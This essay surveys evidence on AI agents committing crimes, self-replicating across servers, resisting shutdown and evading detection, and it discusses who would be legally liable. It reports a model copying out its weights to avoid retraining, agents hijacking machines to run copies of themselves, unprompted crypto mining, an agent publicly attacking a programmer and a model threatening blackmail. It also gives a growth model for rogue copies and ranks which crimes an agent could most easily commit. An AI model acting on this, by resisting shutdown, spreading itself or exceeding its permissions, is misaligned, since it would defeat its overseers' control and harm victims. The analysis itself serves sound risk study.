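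Agents have carried out parts of a theft that uses stolen logins, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But a cryptocurrency exchange guards its payments more closely than a company guards its test data, and no agent has been shown to get from an employee's login to a system that signs payments.

There is even less evidence that an agent could run a deception like the one at Binance. It would have to choose the right employees, invent a company, hold interviews and wait months for an opening. Current software can write the messages and imitate faces and voices, but no published case shows an agent planning and completing such a campaign without people. There is also no published case of an agent laundering a large sum and turning it into ordinary money.

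## Could a criminal agent pay for itself and stay running?

An agent that has stolen money still needs a computer to run on, which it must rent or hijack. Renting requires a steady income, which few agents have had, but an agent that hijacks computers could manage with almost no money. In tests, agents have broken into other machines and started working copies of themselves there. No published case shows an agent that supported itself outside a test and survived attempts to shut it down.

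METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Air, Volkov and colleagues report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that models have since become much better at copying themselves, but AI companies now give this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first listed self-replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. It downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

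### A model of its own

To copy itself fully, an agent has to copy its language model, the software that connects the model to its tools, and its instructions. The model is a file of numbers called weights. One model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s, which are expensive processors made for data centres.

The strongest models run only on their developers' servers. An agent built on Claude or GPT sends every request to those servers, so a developer that notices a crime can close the account and stop every copy that uses it. An ownerless agent would have to steal the weights of such a model or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

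Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying of model weights may be more likely in systems already built to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's research computers, though OpenAI says these were separate from the computers with access to the model.

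The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by four to eight months. A gap this small delays an ownerless agent but doesn't stop it. The gap also helps defenders, who can use the newer models to look for agents that run on older ones.

### Copying on one machine and spreading to others

AISI's RepliBench tests the skills that self-replication requires, such as buying computing power, obtaining model weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from AISI, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

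These tasks are simplified, and AISI scores each one separately. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. AISI also warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try.

Copying on a single machine is easier. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, an open model called Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the destination. A copy on the same machine can keep running if someone closes the original program, but not if they unplug the computer.

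Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether agents could spread to machines they had no access to. They told each agent to break into a server that had a deliberate flaw, install a model there and start it. The Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of a Qwen model because they can't access their own weights.

| Model | Attempts refused | Working copies, as a share of attempts not refused |
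|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 19% | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 and runs on one data-centre processor. In a further test, the researchers started it once on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

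The larger Qwen model's success rate fell along a similar chain, from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy. The model also refused 78 per cent of the attempts at the third step, although Air and colleagues found that rewording a request could often get around refusals.

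The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew where to find it. Outside the tests, an agent would have to search the internet for vulnerable machines with suitable processors, which are still a small fraction of all servers. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

They measured agents' ability to replicate, but not their tendency to do so. Other researchers have seen agents try to replicate without a direct order, but usually after giving them a reason. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when the system they were running came under strain. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80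 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, June 2026) is a review of the subject from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group based at several universities. It uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent that provides an ordinary service might escape and copy itself.

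Allen and colleagues write that models can already copy themselves on one machine but that spreading to outside computers "remains out of reach". This seems to contradict the Palisade experiment, published a month earlier. Their review relies on RepliBench, in which agents had to get computers by methods such as renting them from a cloud company, and had particular trouble with identity checks. The Palisade agents faced no identity checks because they broke into computers. An agent that can't pass an identity check may still be able to spread, but only to machines it can hack.

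A criminal agent might also look for a host that doesn't ask questions about its customers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes decentralised networks that sell the use of AI models through smart contracts. An agent on these networks can generate its private keys inside a sealed part of a processor, where even the person who launched it cannot read them. This protects the agent's money well, but its model still runs on hardware whose owner can turn it off. To survive that, the agent would need copies or backups on several people's machines. Allen and colleagues say that the costs of decentralised AI services still need to be compared carefully with those of ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much extra this protection would cost.

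Agents can also pay people to pass identity checks for them, as human criminals do. This makes each new copy more expensive and creates a witness.

### How fast could the copies multiply?

Suppose an agent spends all its profit on making copies. The numbers in this example are invented. Each copy earns $60 a day and pays $40 a day for its computer. A new copy costs $200 to set up, and hosts or investigators shut down 5 per cent of copies every day. The number of copies is then multiplied each day by

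(1 − s) × (1 + (e − c)/k) = 0.95 × (1 + 20/200) = 1.045

where s is the share shut down, e is what a copy earns, c is its running cost and k is the price of a new copy. The population doubles in about 16 days. If hosts and investigators shut down 10 per cent a day instead, the factor is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the population slowly dies out.

A copy has to earn enough to pay for its replacement before somebody finds it and shuts it down. If the chance of being shut down is 5 per cent a day, a copy lasts about 20 days on average and makes $400, enough for two new copies. At 10 per cent, it lasts about 10 days and makes $200, enough for one new copy, which may be shut down before it earns anything. The break-even rate is about 9.1 per cent a day.

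The running cost of $40 is realistic for a small model. Air and colleagues say Qwen3.6-27B needs a single processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Their larger Qwen model would cost $120 to $192 a day. Progress in small models therefore lowers the running cost, even if it doesn't raise income.

The cost of a new copy includes deposits, failed attempts and payments to anyone who helps with identity checks. If that cost fell from $200 to $100, the population would grow by 14 per cent a day instead of 4.5 per cent.

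Income per copy is the easiest number to get wrong because it depends on how many copies there are. With 5 per cent shut down daily, growth stops once each copy earns less than about $50.53 a day. Ling and colleagues estimate that genuine trade on the payment system x402 is between $670 and $72,000 a day. If the copies captured all of it, it would support about 13 copies at the low estimate and 1,400 at the high one.

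The example also assumes that copies disappear independently, but investigators who learned to recognise one could remove many at once. The growing population reaches 3.7 times its original size in 30 days. If one sweep then removed four-fifths of the copies, about three-quarters of the original number would remain.

### Have agents earned a living?

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes closest to a real test. People built the system and started the agents, but after that the agents had to find money. They have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep, and create successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, some survived and others died out under real market pressure, and some exploited quirks of the platform.

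Their income came from people who bought tokens, so we can learn little from it about whether agents can sell useful work. The same is true of Terminal of Truths, the agent whose token holding was once worth more than a million dollars. A few agents can support themselves on public curiosity, but thousands of copies of one agent would compete for the same speculators.

Selling services has brought in less. Most of the sellers that Ling and colleagues traced from the x402 catalogue had never earned even $10, which pays for five to ten hours on the processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs. Many of these sellers probably weren't agents, so this is better evidence of the market's size than of agents' abilities.

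Claude Opus 5 did better with a simulated vending machine, where its record result works out to a profit of about $29 a day. That would not cover the $40 running cost in the growth example, and Opus 5 is a much stronger model than one that could run for that price. But a vending machine is a small business, so this result doesn't show the most a capable agent could earn.

An ownerless agent would probably make little profit from programming, even though agents can now do much of a programmer's work and a skilled programmer makes far more than $60 a day. Customers can rent the same open model directly, so competition should push the price of the work down towards the cost of the computer it runs on. The agent also has to find customers who will pay a supplier with no name or address.

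Crime might pay better because lawful businesses stay out of it, but human criminals can download the same open models and compete with the agent. The simulated search of smart contracts described earlier made a profit of $218, enough to run one copy for about five days. Issuers can also freeze stolen stablecoins before the agent spends them. A single large theft could fund an agent for years, but it would be too unlikely to rely on.

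### Computers that cost nothing

An agent that takes over other people's computers pays no rent. If c is zero in the example, a copy has to earn only $10.53 a day to keep the population from shrinking. If breaking into a new machine is also free, the copies need no income. They multiply as long as each one captures more than one new machine, on average, before the computer's owner removes it.

Powerful processors are scarce and usually monitored, unlike cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether small models could run on hardware such as unbranded television boxes. One small model got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Small models could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed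 the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the full sequence ran on imitation devices that required no password. Nobody has shown a model spreading between real households.

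Set-up would also be slow. The smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get running on a television box. A larger one had to be spread across fifteen boxes and took 71 to 150 hours. But when each copy of the smaller model left notes for the next, the share of successful set-ups rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf, a large existing network of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting that much power costs $2,400 to $3,840 a day, or two to three cents per copy. A criminal who wanted computing power would do better to rent it. Such a network would be valuable mainly because it is hard to switch off.

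Human criminals already want these boxes, millions of which relay internet traffic for other people without their owners' knowledge. Ordinary malicious software can take over a box without waiting a day or more for a language model to start. But such software usually works only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for, while an AI agent could work out how to use an unfamiliar one.

### Staying hidden

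Agents seem to be worse at hiding than at breaking in. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found them much weaker at tasks that needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent would do. An agent that runs a large model on someone else's server is also easy to notice because it moves huge files and keeps the processors busy.

Air and colleagues reply that AI companies and their customers do this constantly, so the signs are easy to miss. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation needed 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report they cite. If half of the copies lasted at least 10 days, the daily shutdown rate would be about 6.7 per cent. The population in the growth example would still grow, but by less than 3 per cent a day. The industry figure mostly reflects human intruders who were trying to avoid notice, so clumsy agents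 might be noticed sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. For that to happen, the agents would have to survive being shut down and locked out, unlike those in July, and do so on machines far more varied than Hugging Face's.

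*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that agents have broken into systems and out of their test environments, but that a full escape from human control remains hypothetical. Some people already suspect that one has happened. After a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said a contact in the technology industry believed a superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the aviation failure was linked to installing a router, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

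## Which crimes are most plausible, and in what order?

If an agent has to pay for its own computer, or its owner has told it to make money, the crimes it is most likely to commit without orders are small online frauds. Extortion is the least likely of the eight crimes in the table below, although human criminals have already used agents for it. Those cases show what agents can do, but they are much weaker evidence of what agents would start by themselves.

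The table scores each crime from 0 to 2 on six criteria. A higher score always means the crime is easier or more tempting for an agent.

- **Skills:** 2 if agents have done the whole crime or something very close to it, 1 if they have done only parts of it or a simulated version.
- **Identity:** 2 if the agent needs no body or legal identity, 1 if it can use an account that a person opened, 0 if a person has to do some of the work.
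- **Payment:** 2 if the gain comes at once, 0 if it may never come.
- **Concealment:** 2 if victims seldom notice, 0 if they notice immediately.
- **Copies:** 2 if every extra copy of the agent adds about as much as the last, 0 if copies add nothing.
- **Instruction:** 2 if the crime is a short step from a lawful order such as "make money", 0 if it takes a deliberate criminal plan.

| Crime | Skills | Identity | Payment | Concealment | Copies | Instruction | Total | Best arrangement |
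|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Lone agent with copies |
| Theft of computing power | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Lone agent |
| Price-fixing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | Gang (a cartel) |
| Token promotion and market manipulation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Lone agent with copies |
| Theft from smart contracts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Lone agent |
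| Trade in stolen credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Market |
| Crimes through hired people | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Market |
| Extortion and ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Market, sometimes a gang |

These scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could put many of them a point higher or lower. Of the three crimes that total 9, theft of computing power comes first because an agent has actually done it, and price-fixing comes next because many models have done it in tests. If the instruction column counted double, price-fixing and token promotion would overtake theft of computing power, but fraud would stay at the top and extortion at the bottom. The scores leave out how much money a crime brings in, so a crime low in the table could do more damage than one near the top.

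### Online fraud

The simplest fraud needs only a false statement and someone who pays because of it. An agent selling a used laptop might falsely say the battery is new, much as Claude's agents in Emergence World lied about running out of credits. Neither lie requires a criminal plan, and an agent under pressure to sell always has a reason to exaggerate.

Professional fraudsters have adopted AI quickly. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Criminals use chatbots with synthetic voices to call huge numbers of people and pass promising targets to human operators. They also use AI to write scripts for call-centre staff. But Europol describes AI that plans and acts by itself as still "a developing driver for crime", though it expects such AI to raise the threat from fraud to unprecedented levels.

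TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) also puts fraud first. The index covers crimes that involve cryptocurrency and rates them on how common AI is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced its use is. The overall score combines these three ratings, so it is not the percentage of crimes in which criminals use AI. It rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams were the only crime with a "mature" level of adoption, and the drug trade had the lowest level.

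TRM sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it gains when customers worry about AI crime. Its co-founder Esteban Castaño told Fortune (2026) that AI was "a second growth engine" for the business. In TRM's data, mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but roughly half of that growth comes from victims who had asked a chatbot about the scam. Reports in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold. TRM considers this an underestimate, since many victims never realise they were talking to software. But victims are more likely to suspect AI in 2026 than they were in 2022, which would push the figure up.

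An agent can commit a small fraud through its owner's account, but a large operation needs a steady supply of phone numbers and accounts. Europol describes a Latvian network that supplied phone numbers using 40,000 SIM cards in about 1,200 devices. Customers used these numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts. Somebody has to buy such cards in bulk and carry them across borders, where the police can intercept them. An agent could rent numbers from such a network, as human fraudsters do. The agent would have little need for a partner, because it could use copies of itself to talk to each victim separately.

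### Theft of computing power

The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. Computing power is unusually convenient to steal because an agent can use it immediately, without selling or laundering anything. A lone agent also has no reason to share it.

Human thieves now steal access to AI for the same reason, since it lets them use a powerful model while someone else pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. They stole access keys for a company's AI models, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

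The score for concealment is 1 because a firewall caught ROME's mining and large bills tend to attract attention, although three weeks is a long time for a theft to continue. Most lawful tasks need no more computing power than the agent already has, so ordinary instructions are less likely to lead to this crime than to fraud.

### Price-fixing

Several models have fixed prices in simulated shops when told to make as much money as possible. An agent that runs a real shop would already have everything it needs to do the same, including an owner with a legal identity. Each sale at the higher price brings in extra money immediately, and customers can't easily tell whether prices rose because of a cartel or because of higher costs.

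A cartel needs rival sellers, so copies of an agent inside one shop don't help. The members have separate interests and deal with each other every day, so price-fixing is the crime that best fits the idea of a gang, even though the members don't divide up work. Sellers that keep prices high without ever making an agreement may not be breaking the law, so agents could cost shoppers a lot of money without adding much to the crime figures.

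### Token promotion and market manipulation

Terminal of Truths made its money, at least on paper, by talking about a token it held. Promotion becomes fraud or manipulation when the promoter lies about the token or fakes demand for it. An agent told to increase its holdings could go from praising a token to lying about it without changing its plan. Copies of the agent could pose as excited buyers, but the agent earns nothing unless real people buy.

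Manipulating the stock market is harder because a broker will want to know who owns the account. An agent that already trades for its user avoids this problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives an example from IBM in which a user tells an agent to make money by trading shares. The agent collects information from companies' private websites and trades on it, committing insider dealing that the user didn't ask for.

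### Theft from smart contracts

These thefts rank in the middle. An agent could commit them without an identity or a partner and profit within seconds, but agents have managed them only in simulation, and a real victim would notice the loss almost at once.

TRM counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and thinks AI helped thieves find flaws in code. Eight of the attacks, about 4 per cent, accounted for 75 per cent of the losses. TRM attributes about $600 million, or 61 per cent of the total, to North Korea, nearly all of it from two thefts that relied on deceiving people. By these figures, the other 193 attacks took an average of about $1.3 million each. That is far more than the $1,847 per flaw in Anthropic's simulated search, which may not have included the most lucrative kind of contract.

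### Trade in stolen credentials

Stolen passwords and access keys suit a market because a buyer can test one before buying more from the same seller. Human sellers have already automated much of the work. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, a French-speaking operator used ten rented computers to collect access keys that developers had left in 1.8 million phone apps, and also ran a shop for stolen payment cards.

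Trust is still the main difficulty. Europol reports that criminal marketplaces don't last as long as they used to, partly because of police raids, and that administrators often disappear with their users' money. An agent would face the same risks, and might be less able than a person to tell a reliable market from a trap.

OpenAI's agents used stolen logins during the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared them with each other for free. An agent that finds a password during a task has an obvious reason to use it. Starting a business to sell passwords would be a much bigger step, so the score for instruction is 0.

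### The AI criminal mastermind

Krook, of the University of Antwerp, argues that an AI agent could soon hire people to carry out parts of a crime through websites where people offer to do odd jobs. The agent would need a user's payment card or login. It would divide its plan into errands that look harmless by themselves, post them as separate jobs, tell each worker only what they need to know, and pay them on completion. A person who rents a van or registers a company might never learn what it was for.

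In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs a pyramid scheme and hires people to set up a company, arrange its finances and hold meetings. The scheme is running within weeks, and the user, who never wanted a crime, is horrified. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the agent can manage a business for weeks without any worker becoming suspicious. Even a worker who knows very little could also become a witness.

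Some websites already let AI agents hire people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs directly through software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 public job postings there on 20 February and found that 99 had come through software channels rather than the ordinary website. The median pay was $25.

Some postings were odd but harmless. One agent wanted someone to hand its user, David, a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. The researchers classed about 35 postings as abusive. Eight asked workers to open accounts in bulk or provide similar services, and four asked them to impersonate someone, for example in job interviews. One asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

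That last job resembles a mastermind's errand, but nobody has shown that an agent thought of it. People can use the software channels too, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind any of the agents. Few jobs seem to have led to work. Employers had filled less than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places they advertised, despite tens of thousands of applications. There is therefore no confirmed case of an agent choosing a crime by itself and hiring unsuspecting people to carry it out.

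About 12 per cent of jobs on RentAHuman were abusive by the researchers' main classification, and 17 per cent by the count in their test of screening rules. That share is not unusual for such a website. Earlier studies that they cite found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, where the employers were people. But RentAHuman makes it easier for software to recruit people. Workers also can't tell who is hiring them, since the site listed the employer as "human" in 300 of the 303 postings.

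A market suits these crimes better than a gang does, because the agent needs most workers only once. Keeping them together would give them time to compare their instructions.

### Extortion and ransomware

Extortion comes last, even though agents have already done most of the work in some cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) disclosed that a criminal had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, for large-scale data extortion. According to TRM, the agent ran nearly the whole operation against at least 17 organisations, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. But a person chose to extort the victims and stood to collect the money.

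In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first fully agentic ransomware attack. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. After the initial break-in, the agent moved through the victim's network, stole passwords and encrypted files with no person directing the technical work. But it gave the victim no reliable way to pay. TRM concludes that JadePuffer solved the problem of carrying out an attack but not the separate problem of making money from it.

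An agent that could accept payment would still have to convince the victim that it was worth paying. Europol reports that extortionists now rely more on threats to publish stolen data than on locking files. A victim who pays is then buying a promise of silence that no one can verify. Human groups build brand names partly so that victims will trust such promises, but an unknown agent would have no record of keeping its word.

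The agent could rent what it lacks from ransomware services, which offer negotiation, money laundering and websites for publishing stolen data in return for a share of the ransom. Qilin, one of the largest, lets its customers keep 80 to 85 per cent. Buying services on a market is therefore the easiest way into extortion. Some human groups are instead gangs in the full sense, keeping the same trusted members for years and doing everything themselves. Agents with lasting memories might eventually do this too.

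Threats that involve no money are more plausible. Krook mentions an experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a user's affair. In a real case from February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Both agents were trying to protect or achieve something, and a threat or an insult took little effort.

### How much work do people still do?

The best-known case of an agent doing most of a hacker's work is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The company noticed it in mid-September 2025 and announced it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign "with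 high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion, from studying targets to preparing stolen data for removal. If people did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The increase would be smaller if their share consisted of slow decisions, such as which targets to attack and what to steal. Anthropic describes the operations as autonomous "with human supervision".

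Some security experts doubted Anthropic's claims, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted at the time. Anthropic has the records of what Claude did, but it also sells Claude. The 80-90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because one human decision may matter more than a thousand automated steps. Spies also don't have to collect a ransom or launder money, so the GTG-1002 campaign is better evidence about AI's ability to break into systems than about its ability to commit crime for profit.

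Later cases show the same pattern. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make hacking tools such as malware. The most dangerous users stood out more for how well they organised the AI's work than for their technical skill.

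In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the hacking operations it describes, while people set the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. When security software detected a Russian espionage group's tools, agents rebuilt them, and the group stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. In one theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the average criminal probably still does much more by hand.

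### Will people remain the main offenders?

For years, crimes that people order agents to commit will probably be more common and do more harm than crimes that agents choose themselves. People already want the money, and they can supply the bank accounts, targets and buyers that agents lack. They also repeat crimes that make money, while an agent that breaks the law during a task usually stops when the task ends, even if the crime was profitable.

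The known crimes that agents committed without orders have brought them almost nothing. By comparison, TRM identified $35 billion in cryptocurrency scams in 2025. Agents acting without orders would need about 190,000 thefts the size of those in Anthropic's simulated search to match 1 per cent of that.

However, ordered crime could turn into unordered crime. Krook considers a user who asks an agent for one crime and gets a larger or unrelated one that nobody ordered. An operation that repairs its own tools might also keep running after the police arrest its owner, until its money runs out or someone closes its accounts. No published case shows this, but the Russian group's agents already did such repairs.

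Human criminals are also building the services that agents would need. An agent might be able to rent an account in somebody else's name, or pay a ransomware service to collect its money. Such a service could provide JadePuffer's missing payment system. These services strengthen Campedelli's objection to treating AI only as a tool, because an agent could become a customer of organised crime long before it could run a gang.

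## Who is responsible when no human ordered the crime, and what could prevent it?

When an AI agent commits a crime that nobody asked for, a court may have no one to convict, although victims may be able to sue the people and companies behind the agent. Serious offences usually require a criminal act and a guilty mind. An agent can carry out the act, but a court can't try it because it has no legal personality. Its user can stand trial but may not have intended anything illegal. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

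The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, is less alarmed. It points out that the law has never held someone liable for every harm, according to Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law*. For example, if a robot injures a child although its maker took every reasonable precaution, the maker may not be negligent. The Commission thinks a gap in liability justifies new law only if it is unacceptable given the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

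### "Make me lots of money"

Krook concludes that if an AI agent told to "make me lots of money" sets up a pyramid scheme, neither the user nor the developer is criminally liable, because neither intended the crime. That is probably right for fraud, which requires dishonesty. But some offences require only recklessness, or knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A user who had read about agents breaking the law, and still turned off the setting that makes the agent ask permission, would be easier to convict of such an offence. A user who was innocent at first may also become guilty if they discover the scheme and keep the money it makes afterwards, because they then know where the money came from.

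To convict the developer, prosecutors would usually have to show that someone at the company had the required state of mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that this approach fails because the AI system's own decisions separate the people from the act, and that blame then tends to fall on the nearest human. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead.

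In the pyramid scheme, the nearest human could be someone the agent hired to book a meeting room. The law protects such helpers if they know nothing about the crime, but a helper who suspects fraud and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty. In a sixteenth-century English case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. Responsibility passed to the person who had planned the crime. In the pyramid scheme, it would pass to the agent, not to any human behind it.

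The company that rents the agent a server will usually know nothing about the scheme either. Under European Union law, a host is generally not liable for illegal activity unless it learns of the activity and fails to act quickly. A victim might therefore achieve more by reporting the scheme to the host than by suing the host.

### Who would pay?

Civil claims are easier to prove than crimes, because a victim may only have to show that a company was careless or that its product was defective. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The common law is stricter than this comparison suggests, since a tiger's owner generally has to pay for the harm it causes even if the cage was properly locked.

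Krook wants a similar rule, strict liability, to apply to users when a risk is common knowledge and to developers when they cause public harm. Victims would have a clearer claim, but users and small developers would have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. Many would need insurance, which could make lawful agents too expensive for them.

One objection to holding the agent itself liable is that it usually has no money to pay with. Huq cites this objection from the legal scholar Robert Rhee, along with the Law Commission's concern that making AI a legal person could shield its developers. A company might give its riskiest work to an agent that has no money. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch instead propose appointing a "Responsible Person" for an AI system, who would commit a crime by neglecting specified duties. The user of the money-making agent would then know in advance who had to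 supervise it, though an ownerless agent would have no such person.

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor propose deterring an AI that treats punishment as a cost by setting a penalty that cancels the expected gain from a crime. For the theft described earlier, which costs $50 to attempt and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $1,000, a penalty of about $56 for each failure would remove the average profit. If the theft succeeded nine times out of ten, the penalty would have to be $8,500. But penalties only work if the agent has something to lose, and many agents don't. As an alternative, they propose an AI that checks each plan against the law and rejects illegal ones, which requires turning legal rules into something software can apply reliably.

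Victims of small losses may have no practical remedy. In *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, MacCleery (2026) says "probably no one" is liable when a planted instruction makes an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. A lawyer might find a claim against the developer, but the case would cost more than $500.

Contracts can also change who pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. People who lost money in a pyramid scheme never agreed to those terms, so they could still try to sue the provider. The terms mainly affect whether the provider can pass the cost on to its customer.

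### Why two agents can't conspire

Conspiracy law lets prosecutors charge gang members for agreeing to commit a crime, even if they never complete it. The general US federal conspiracy offence requires "two or more persons". Companies count as persons but AI agents don't, so an agreement between two agents doesn't meet this requirement.

An agreement between a human and an AI agent involves only one person. American federal courts have held in a similar situation that a suspect can't conspire solely with an undercover government agent who is only pretending to agree. Some states do convict in such cases, but those cases still involve two people.

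If two users' agents agree on a crime without telling them, the users themselves have not agreed to anything. But in contract law, a model American statute of 1999 lets software agents form a binding contract for their users even if no person reviewed it. A court might use similar reasoning to hold two shops to the consequences of a price-fixing deal between their agents. Criminal conspiracy also requires intent, however, and the users would have none. A gang of agents could therefore meet all four conditions for a gang and still fall outside conspiracy law, which prosecutors often use against gangs.

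Encouraging a crime raises the same difficulty. In 2023 an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, planning to kill the queen. A chatbot had told him his purpose was "very wise". Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

### Lawsuits and bills of 2026

Prosecutors do not seem to have filed any criminal charges over the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Some legal experts told Tucker that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, since there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

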